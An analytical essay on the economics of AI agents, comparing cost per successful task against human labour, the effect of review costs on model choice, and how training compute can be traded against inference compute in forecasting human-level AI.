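cost per success = c × t × 2^(t/h)

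The exponential term comes from paying for more and more failed attempts. For an agent that costs $10 an hour and has a two-hour half-life, compared with a person who costs $120 an hour, the formula gives:

| Task length | Chance of success | AI cost per success | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | $14 | $120 |
| 2 hours | 50% | $40 | $240 |
| 4 hours | 25% | $160 | $480 |
| 8 hours | 6% | $1,280 | $960 |
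| 16 hours | 0.4% | $40,960 | $1,920 |

The agent is cheaper than the person for tasks of up to about 7.2 hours. Cutting its price tenfold would raise that limit to 13.8 hours, while doubling its half-life would raise it to 14.3 hours. For long tasks, then, a modest gain in reliability can help as much as a very large fall in price.

The table assumes that nobody notices a failure until the end. Suppose instead an employer can split the eight-hour task into eight one-hour parts, with an automatic test after each. The agent then repeats only the parts that fail, and the expected cost drops from $1,280 to $113 plus the cost of the tests. This seems a strong reason to expect agents to become affordable sooner for work with good intermediate tests, such as programming.

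A constant failure rate is only an approximation. Ord noted that people's success rates fall less steeply on long tasks, perhaps because people notice and correct their mistakes. Some recent models don't fit the pattern well either. Amazon (2026) reports pass rates of 85.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 78.7 per cent for Fable 5.2 on its internal coding tasks. On a separate set of very long tasks, Opus scored 60.1 per cent and Fable 72.6 per cent. If each model had a single half-life, the one that did better on the shorter tasks should also have done better on the long ones. The two sets may differ in more than length, but the result suggests that extrapolating from short tasks to long ones is risky.

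### Spending and success in real workplaces

OpenAI is one example of how much an employer with good access to agents will spend on them for its staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the top users reach $23,000 a day.

Over an eight-hour day, $2,400 comes to $300 an hour, which is 2.5 times the wage in Ord's comparison. If OpenAI's margins are 40 to 50 per cent, the computing costs it $1,200 to $1,440. But when chips are scarce, OpenAI could sell the same capacity to customers, so the list price may be closer to what it gives up. The spending is good evidence that OpenAI finds the agents useful alongside its researchers, but without a count of the finished work, it doesn't show that they can replace a researcher for $2,400 a day.

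OpenAI's success rates help estimate the cost per completed task, though only for certain kinds of work. In October 2026, agents completed without human help an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. If attempts cost the same in both months and failures were independent, the cost per success would have halved. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing code that serves models, so an agent would need about 1.3 attempts per success at monitoring and four at writing the code.

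Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so these rates may not apply to the rest of their work. According to the news site The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours in OpenAI's September figures had needed human intervention. A calculation that treats every success as unaided would miss some of that human labour. OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

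Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* a trial of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A second round in November tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on Epoch AI's index of general capability. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

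That 65 per cent is the share of a marking scheme that the models satisfied, so using it as p in the affordability condition would be a mistake. Meeting two thirds of the requirements doesn't mean that an editor would accept the article two thirds of the time, and if the employer would reject every draft, p is zero.

The draft could still save money if a person finishes it. Suppose a task costs $400 when a person does all of it, and the AI's draft costs $27. If reading and repairing the draft takes 60 per cent of the original time, the total is $267, a saving of a third. If it takes 95 per cent, the total is $407, which is more than the task would have cost without the draft. For work at this level, repair time affects the total far more than the price of tokens does.

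### A cheap model against a reliable one

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is a model that customers can download and run themselves. Amazon reports that it passed 65.4 per cent of the company's internal coding tasks at an average cost of $1.41 per task. Opus 5.5 passed 85.3 per cent. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) cites Amazon's claim that Ergo cost a tenth as much as Opus, which implies about $14.10 per task for Opus.

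If automatic tests can identify the successes for almost nothing, the costs per success are

Ergo: $1.41 / 0.654 = $2.16

Opus 5.5: $14.10 / 0.853 = $16.53

Ergo's lower pass rate reduces its cost advantage from a factor of 10 to 7.7. The gap may be smaller in other work. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Bien ran both models once on a podcast transcript and calculated a cost of $0.21 to $0.35 for Ergo and $1.04 for Opus. Half of the Opus cost was for writing to the cache. Opus also returned 32 verified links to Ergo's 20, so these costs are not for equal output.

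### When checking reverses the ranking

If a person reviews every attempt, K is R/p again, and the cost per accepted result is (C + R)/p:

| Cost of one review | Ergo | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.16 | $16.53 |
| $10 | $17 | $28 |
| $40 | $63 | $63 |
| $86 | $134 | $117 |
| $120 | $186 | $157 |

The ranking reverses when a review costs about $40, or 20 minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. Above that, Opus is cheaper because the reviewer has fewer failures to read. In the $86 row, which uses the average review cost from GDPval, the model that costs a tenth as much to run is 14 per cent more expensive to use.

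On harder tasks, the reversal comes sooner. If Ergo always costs a tenth as much as Opus, the break-even review cost, as a multiple of the cost of one Ergo attempt, is

(10 × Ergo's pass rate − Opus's pass rate) / (Opus's pass rate − Ergo's pass rate)

This comes to 29 on the ordinary coding tasks but only 3.7 on Amazon's very long tasks, of which Ergo passed 20.5 per cent and Opus 60.1 per cent. Each attempt at a long task would cost more than $1.41, but reviewing it would probably take longer too.

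Checking can cost more than the model even when failures are rare. The analyst firm Signal65 calculated that $100 buys 41 correct tasks from Fable 5.1 and 1,295 from the small model Qwen3.8-27B. At Fable's failure rate, about 140 of 10,000 jobs a month would fail. If catching them means reviewing every job at $5 each, the reviews would cost $50,000, about twice the bill for Fable.

So far the Ergo comparison has assumed that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. A more cautious plan is to let the model try once and have a person do the task if it fails. Both models then need one review per task, so the review cost no longer affects which is cheaper. Opus costs $12.69 more per attempt but leaves 19.9 fewer tasks per hundred for people to do, so it is cheaper when a person would charge more than about $64 for the task, the cost of 32 minutes of the engineer's time.

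An employer could also try Ergo first and use Opus only on the failures. In the least favourable case, where Ergo solves nothing that Opus can't, this approach solves the same 85.3 per cent of tasks as Opus alone and cuts the model bill from $14.10 to $6.29 per task. But it requires 35 more reviews per hundred tasks, so it saves money only if a review costs less than about $23.

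## Trading training compute against inference compute

A developer can often reach the same performance by spending more compute on training and less on each task, or the other way round. A company that can't yet afford the training run for a human-level AI might do a smaller run and get the same work from the model by paying more each time it uses it. The cost of running the first human-level systems therefore depends partly on how far developers can trade training compute against inference compute, and at what rate.

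### Four ways to make the exchange

The most general method is to train a smaller model on more data. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, three times as much as running the model, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each weight. The Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, implies that a fixed training budget produces the best model at about 20 training tokens per parameter. But the law doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterward. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore overtrain, which means training a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or 286 per parameter, and Google trained Gemma-7B on 857 per parameter. Overtraining requires a lot of data, but it doesn't require a way to check the model's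 answers.

Repeated sampling saves training compute instead. A weaker model attempts a problem many times, and a checker picks out a right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 5 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 64 per cent in 20 attempts and over 99 per cent in 100. The formula applies to a single problem, not to an average over a set, because the set may include problems that the model never solves.

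Right answers are useful only if a checker can identify them. Programmers can run tests on code, and software such as Lean can verify a formal proof. For other work, developers often take the most common answer or train a reward model, a second model that scores answers.

Tree search uses the extra compute on parts of an answer. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations and uses most of its compute on the promising ones. This requires a way to score unfinished work. In a game, the network can learn to do this because the rules determine who won each practice game. For language models, researchers train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution so that the search can drop weak partial solutions early.

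Longer reasoning needs no checker while the model is in use, and the model can correct some of its own mistakes as it reasons. But developers teach this skill through reinforcement learning, which needs a reliable way to decide which practice answers to reward.

### Early measurements

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models and varied the number of positions that some of the 9 × 9 models searched before each move from 1 to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, down to the minimum of one position. Jones had expected compute to help much more at test time, when it has to improve only one move, than in training, when it has to improve play in general.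 The measurement is unusually clean, but Hex has simple rules and a definite winner, and the project used only about 500 GPU-hours of training.

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI compared several techniques in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). For each one they estimated a "span of efficient exchange", the range over which a developer can swap one kind of compute for the other at a marginal rate better than 6 to 1. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists the largest spans they found, in orders of magnitude:

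| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pruning (removing parameters from a trained model) | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 |

When checking answers takes little compute, a developer can cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 by using a million times as much inference compute. That is a poor rate, but no other technique works over nearly as wide a range. For the other techniques, Villalobos and Atkinson suggested a rule of thumb that each saves about one order of magnitude of one kind of compute and increases the other by somewhat more than one. They thought that combining techniques could extend the saving to two or three orders of magnitude, which is enough for a forecast or a law based on training compute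 alone to miss a capable system. However, overtraining and pruning combine badly because both make the model smaller.

Two studies from 2024 tested this exchange on language models in more detail. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at problems in mathematics and programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt. Five attempts at every problem with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 and solved 29.6 per cent, while one attempt with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7 per cent. Each solved problem therefore cost about 12 cents with DeepSeek and 64 cents with Claude, provided the software's tests can identify the right attempt.

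Whether a smaller or larger model makes better use of inference compute depends on the task. When Brown and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models the same inference compute, the 8-billion-parameter model solved more mathematics problems than the 70-billion-parameter one, but the larger model almost always did better on competitive programming.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, also counted the training compute. They took a version of Google's PaLM 2, let it search or revise its answers to 500 competition mathematics problems, and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. Both had the same total budget for training and use. The smaller model could spend whatever it saved in training on extra inference, and the size of that bonus depends on R, the number of tokens the developer expects to generate in use divided by the number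 in training. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can multiply its inference compute by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

For M = 14, this is about 258 when R is 0.16, 63 when R is 0.79 and 16 when R is 22. With light use, the smaller model therefore got a very large amount of extra test-time compute, and it generally did better on all but the harder questions. The larger model tended to do better as use grew or the questions got harder. On the hardest fifth of the questions, extra test-time compute barely helped.

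Snell and colleagues' design favoured the smaller model in two ways. They gave the larger model no extra test-time compute. They also chose the smaller model's strategy according to each question's difficulty, but left the 2,048 samples per question used to measure difficulty out of the compute budget. A widely used human-level AI would generate far more tokens than it was trained on, so their results suggest that its developer should favour more training.

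### Exchange rates for reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have traded training compute against inference compute mostly by having models reason for longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord derived an exchange rate from the two charts OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on AIME problems from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, half the slope. At that rate, a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

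Later models fit this pattern. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on programming problems, but this is weaker evidence because outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

Even at this rate, the first increases in reinforcement learning saved a lot of inference compute for little extra training compute. If reinforcement learning grows from 1 to 10 per cent of the compute used for pre-training (the initial training on text), total training compute rises by only 9 per cent, while every answer needs a third as many tokens. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord thought in November 2025 that the leading companies were close to that point,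 and that most further gains from this kind of training would come with higher running costs.

He also estimated that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He assumed that 100 times as much pre-training is worth 1,000 times as much inference, a rate he attributes both to Jones and to Villalobos and Atkinson. But Jones's rate gives a factor of 225, which would lower his estimate from a million times to about 50,000, still far more than anyone could afford.

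Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference often seems more efficient than extra reinforcement learning, but considers the 10,000-fold figure poorly supported because it rests on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord had found a version that marks the relative scale, which answers part of that objection. The more serious problem is that the slope depends on the training algorithm. In one experiment at a much smaller scale, one algorithm had more than twice the slope of another. If OpenAI has doubled its slope since o3, scaling up reinforcement learning would now help as much as scaling up inference by the same factor.

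Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the reasoning model built from it. The central estimate is a factor of 10, with a range from 1 to 100. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, and the longer thinking multiplied the number of output tokens by 10 to 20. If each contributed a factor of about three, one order of magnitude of pre-training compute was equivalent to 2 to 2.6 orders of magnitude of inference compute. This means replacing pre-training takes more inference compute than Jones found, though the range is wide enough to include his result.

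Reasoning models also compare less favorably with ordinary models at equal compute than at equal size. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that small reasoning models wrote answers 7 to 15 times as long as those of ordinary models of the same size. On multiple-choice questions, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters needed a fifth of the training compute of a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model to reach similar accuracy. On open-ended questions that required reasoning, the reasoning models were about as efficient as the ordinary ones.

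A larger model may not need fewer reasoning tokens to solve a problem. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested one family of models on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of increasing size. Larger models could solve bigger problems, with diminishing gains, but the number of tokens they needed didn't fall systematically. Each token takes more compute on a larger model, so in a case like this a larger model can save inference compute only by failing less often.

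Overtraining avoids this difficulty because it reduces the inference compute needed per token. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how a developer should train a model that will make many attempts at each problem. They fitted formulas to 106 small models, with 5 to 901 million parameters, and compared models with the same training budget and the same inference budget. On a set of simple reasoning problems, a model with 37 million parameters solved 57.9 per cent, while the best model from the standard Chinchilla range, with 901 million, solved 18.4 per cent. The small model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and could make 27 attempts at each problem within the inference budget, while the large model could make only one.

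The overtrained models did better on all eight sets of problems, and still did better after further training on three of them. But Roberts and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect checker. Scores on some of the sets were also close to zero, and nobody knows whether the result holds for models thousands of times larger.

### The cheapest split

A measured exchange rate also determines how a developer should divide a budget. Let T be the compute for training, I the compute for each task and N the number of tasks. Suppose that performance stays the same as long as

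T^a × I^b

stays constant, where a and b measure how much each kind of compute contributes. The developer wants to make the total, T + N × I, as small as possible.

If the developer raises T by 1 per cent, I can fall by a/b per cent without any loss of performance. The change costs 1 per cent of T and saves a/b per cent of N × I. It is worth making as long as the saving is larger than the cost, so at the cheapest point the two are equal:

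T = (a/b) × N × I

Training and total inference should therefore be in the ratio a to b. Calculus also gives this ratio. With performance fixed, I is proportional to T^(−a/b), so the derivative of the total with respect to T is 1 − (a/b) × N × I / T, which is zero when T / (N × I) = a/b.

If one order of magnitude of training compute replaces 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference compute, which is close to Jones's rate, then a is 1.2 times b, and training should take 1.2/2.2 of the total, or about 55 per cent. Suppose a developer plans to spend 10^26 FLOP on training and 10^27 FLOP on inference for a trillion tasks. Raising training compute to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP cuts inference compute to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the same work takes about half as much total compute.

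The best ratio of training compute to total inference compute doesn't depend on the number of tasks, but both amounts grow with it. If the developer expects 100 times as many tasks, the best plan uses about 8 times as much training compute and a twelfth as much compute per task. A system built for mass use should therefore be much cheaper to run per task than an equally capable one built for a few customers.

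Ege Erdil derived the same rule in Epoch AI's essay on allocating compute. He rounded the exchange rate to one for one, which gives an even split, and concluded that spending on training and inference should be similar. The difference from 55 per cent hardly matters, since in the example above an even split needs only 0.4 per cent more compute than the best one. For one kind of spending to be ten times the other, an order of magnitude of training would have to be worth more than ten orders of magnitude of inference, or less than a tenth of one, and none of the measured rates is close to either.

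Erdil also made a rough check against OpenAI's operations. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that it generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A large training run at the time used around 10 trillion tokens, each needing three times as much compute as a generated token, so one training run and a year of inference used nearly equal amounts of compute.

The rule applies to reinforcement learning if pre-training is held fixed. At Ord's rate, a is half of b, so a developer should increase reinforcement learning until it uses half as much compute as all later inference. When o1 came out, reinforcement learning used far less than that, which helps explain why the first increases achieved so much for the compute they used.

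A FLOP can cost more at inference than in training, because chips generating text spend so much time waiting for memory. When it does, the ratio a to b applies to the money spent on each. Developers also don't fully know how many tasks customers will bring or fully control how much compute each task gets, though the rule assumes they do. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, each with five or six settings for reasoning effort, so its customers partly decide how much compute each task gets.

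### Where the exchange stops

Every technique for saving inference compute has a limit. Jones's programs couldn't search fewer than one position, and a language model has to write at least the answer. If demand keeps growing after a developer has reached these limits, inference will eventually make up most of total compute. Erdil considered this the most likely way for his conclusion to fail.

The tradeoff also has a limit in the other direction, because test-time compute can't help with a problem that the model has no real chance of solving. Brown and colleagues gave Pythia, an older family of models, 10,000 attempts at each problem in a competitive programming set, and the models solved none. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some tasks that earlier models couldn't have done with any amount of test-time compute.

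This limit may be rising. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) describes some models that stop improving once compute per task exceeds the largest amount used in their training, and newer ones that keep improving far beyond it. He expects better management of long contexts and teams of agents to extend the range further. If he is right, the spans measured in 2023 are too short for current models.

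The lack of a reliable checker is harder to overcome. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts on a set of mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. But when they chose one answer by voting or with a reward model, the share answered correctly rose at most from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. A vote can't find a right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, and their reward model did little better.

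Searching harder against an imperfect checker can make the results worse. Snell and colleagues found that on easy questions, one form of tree search lost accuracy as its budget grew, because it found answers that the reward model scored too highly. Some of these answers were padded with repetitive steps, and others were only one or two steps long. Automatic tests are also imperfect, and 11.3 per cent of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code.

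With a good checker, extra inference compute can replace a large amount of training compute. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on a mathematics test, though the best method for using inference compute depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified mathematical model, in which extra inference beats extra training only when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough.

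Most office work has no such checker, and paying people to review every attempt can cost far more than the compute. Longer reasoning avoids this expense but doesn't help with every task. Epoch AI found essentially no gain from longer reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, and little on tests of creative writing or guessing a photo's location. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning before translating a sentence raised the cost and slightly lowered the translation's quality.

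Delay can rule out an otherwise worthwhile exchange. A model writes its reasoning one token after another, so ten times as much reasoning takes about ten times as long. On the invented server with 38 agent sessions, each session gets about 33 tokens a second, so a million tokens of reasoning would take more than eight hours. Separate attempts can run at the same time if there are enough chips. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that voting among parallel attempts reached the same accuracy on a mathematics test up to 1.6 times faster than one long chain of reasoning, although the long chain used fewer tokens. Parallel attempts help only when answers can be compared or checked. For urgent work where that isn't possible, overtraining a smaller model is often the better choice, because a smaller model also writes each token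 faster.

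## Replacing a single training-compute threshold

Many forecasts assume that human-level AI will appear at a single threshold of training compute, and then estimate when a developer could afford that much. This works only if models trained with the same amount of compute have about the same ability. That assumption fails for reasoning models, because the same trained model can perform at very different levels depending on how much compute it uses for each answer.

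### One model, several levels of ability

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, gives three scores for the same model on the 2024 AIME mathematics exams. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 per cent. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83 per cent. Using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 per cent, which would put o1 among the top 500 students in the United States. The older GPT-4o solved 12 per cent.

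The announcement gives a similar example from programming. OpenAI trained o1 further in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. The second result relied on the contest's grader to identify the programs that worked, so it is informative only about jobs where work can be checked as reliably.

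Ord derived his exchange rate between reinforcement learning and inference from two charts in the same announcement. Both plot o1's single-attempt accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor. One chart varies the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other varies the compute used for each answer. Accuracy rises in a roughly straight line on both.

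These charts are hard to reconcile with a training-compute threshold, because every point on both has almost the same total training compute. The gains on the test-time chart come with no change in training. Those on the other chart come from more reinforcement learning, but this was such a small part of training that the total hardly changes. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that it added about 1 per cent to the compute used to train the first reasoning models.

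Inferring training compute from ability fails too. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* uses benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of some models whose developers don't publish it, such as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It doesn't do this for o1, because the extra inference compute raises o1's scores.

### What the charts hide about cost

A straight line on a logarithmic compute axis means that each equal gain in score multiplies the cost by the same factor. On the test-time chart, a hundredfold increase in compute adds about 60 percentage points, or about 30 for each tenfold increase. If o1 could score 20 per cent at a cost of 1 cent per problem, it would need 10 cents to score 50 per cent and a dollar to score 80 per cent.

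Ord's essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) argues that readers tend to mistake such lines for fast progress because they are used to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, such as those of transistor counts, where a straight line means exponential improvement. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line means that cost grows exponentially. Ord adds that the repeated-sampling experiments by Brown and colleagues also produced nearly straight lines between about 20 and 80 per cent, so the shape of the line can't show whether a model is reasoning well or just getting a lot of tries. He guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but considers the charts weak evidence for it.

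A steeper line or a higher ceiling would be better evidence of progress. Ord's example is a METR chart that compares people with several 2024 models on machine-learning research tasks. The people's line is steeper, which means extra time raised their scores more than it raised the models' scores.

OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so outsiders can't tell how much compute any of the scores required. The two charts also look alike, although one shows compute used once, in training, and the other shows compute used again for every task.

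Even a chart that includes prices can mislead. ARC Prize originally estimated that the cheaper setting of the o3 preview cost about $20 a puzzle. Ord (2025) noticed in April that the estimate had risen to $200, and presumed that the expensive setting had gone from $3,000 to $30,000. ARC Prize now lists $26 and $4,560 for the two settings. Its chart also didn't show o1 and o3 at the same cost, so it was unclear how much of o3's higher score came from a better model and how much from spending more.

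Ord concluded in January 2025 that the expensive o3 result was a preview of what would be economical in about five years, assuming that costs fell fourfold a year. He was right that the ability was far from affordable then, but its price fell much faster than he expected. A model matched the score for 2 cents a puzzle after nineteen months.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Each earlier generation of GPT was about 100 times the size of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, but it was better at many useful tasks, including programming and search.

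Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match that performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. This cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of nine. These are round numbers for illustration, and the true factor depends on the benchmark.

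OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model. The company also needed more good training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at programming than OpenAI's, and customers had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model would also be cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

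A forecaster who had taken GPT-4.5's training compute as the threshold for GPT-5's abilities would have predicted that they would arrive later than they did. But not all of the saving in training compute came from greater efficiency. Epoch AI attributed about half of the improvement that reasoning brought to Claude 3.7 Sonnet to longer thinking, which users pay for with each query. If GPT-5 is similar, some of the cost moved from training to use.

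The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. It is also unclear how to count the compute used to train a large model that generates data for a smaller one. A training-compute threshold is ambiguous unless the forecaster first specifies which compute counts.

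Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary because developers were rapidly increasing post-training compute, by one estimate tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would soon stop being a small addition to pre-training. That forecast seems to have been right. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, in its largest training run so far. Reasoning lowered the training compute needed for a given ability, but developers still wanted larger runs.

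### Comparing models with more and less training

The GPT-5 case doesn't show how much inference compute it takes to make up for a smaller training run. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tried to measure this from public test results. He did the work as a fellow of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The ban would be much less effective if inference could easily replace training.

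Ruiloba Portilla combined Artificial Analysis' test results with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He grouped the models into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and grouped their test runs by tokens used. For each combination of band and token group, he averaged the ten best scores. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, he found where each band's curve of score against tokens crossed 70 per cent. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach that score, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

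He reports this as an exchange of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training. The token counts give about 1.2, because 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, and the logarithm of 14.4 is 1.16. (The published figure may come from dividing 14.4 by ten instead of taking the logarithm.) For the figure to be 1.4, the models with less training would have needed 2.8 million tokens.

The corrected figure is close to the rate that Jones measured in Hex, but it is much less precise than this suggests. Two models whose bands are nominally one order of magnitude apart could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude in training compute, which would put the exchange rate anywhere between 1 to 2.3 and 1 to 0.8. Most developers of closed models don't disclose their training compute, so the bands are based on estimates. The comparison is also between different groups of models, some newer than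 others, rather than versions of one model.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. Models trained with more compute usually have more parameters, so they use more FLOP per token. If both groups followed the Chinchilla law, the models with ten times the training compute would have about 3.2 times as many parameters. The models with less training compute would need 14.4 times as many tokens but only 4.5 times as much inference compute, so one order of magnitude of training compute would trade for about 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute. Developers no longer follow that law closely, so the correction could be smaller.

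Two open models that OpenAI released on the same date, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute and scored higher at every token budget. For the same proportional increase in tokens, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. On tau2-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder tests, although each model's gain from extra tokens was estimated from only two settings of reasoning effort. An exchange rate between training and inference compute measured on exam questions may therefore be too optimistic for the hardest parts of a job.

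### A curve in place of the threshold

A forecaster can replace the threshold with a curve showing all the combinations of training compute and inference compute per task that reach the same ability. The curve is roughly L-shaped when plotted on logarithmic axes, with training on the horizontal axis and inference on the vertical. The vertical arm marks the minimum training compute needed however much inference is used, and the horizontal arm marks the minimum inference compute needed however much training is used. Between the arms, the curve slopes downwards at the exchange rate between training and inference.

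To use the curve, the forecaster starts from one pair, such as the training threshold in an existing forecast and the running cost that goes with it. Let m be the factor by which a developer is willing to increase inference compute per task, x the orders of magnitude of inference that replace one of training, and g the yearly growth in the largest training run. Then

training compute needed = original threshold / m^(1/x)

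years earlier = log m / (x × log g)

Suppose a forecast puts human-level AI at 10^30 FLOP of training and $1 an hour to run. With an exchange of 1 to 1.2 and training compute growing fivefold a year, the formulas give:

| Inference compute per task | Running cost per hour | Training compute needed | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the forecast | $1 | 10^30 FLOP | 0 |
| 10 times | $10 | 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.2 |
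| 100 times | $100 | 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | $1,000 | 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.6 |

In the last row, the developer uses three more orders of magnitude of inference compute and needs 3/1.2, or 2.5, fewer orders of magnitude of training compute. Training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the first demonstration comes about 3.6 years earlier than the threshold implies, but at 1,000 times the running cost.

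The curve also gives a date for any other running cost. If the human wage is $50 an hour, the developer can use 50 times as much inference as in the original forecast, which brings the date forward by 2.0 years. At that wage, the system is too expensive to replace a worker for the first 1.6 years after it can be demonstrated. Its cost falls during that time because each year's larger training run cuts the inference needed by a factor of 5^1.2, or about 7. Cheaper chips and better software would shorten the wait. But multiplying this factor of 7 by a historical rate of price decline would count some of the benefit of larger training runs twice, because past declines already include it.

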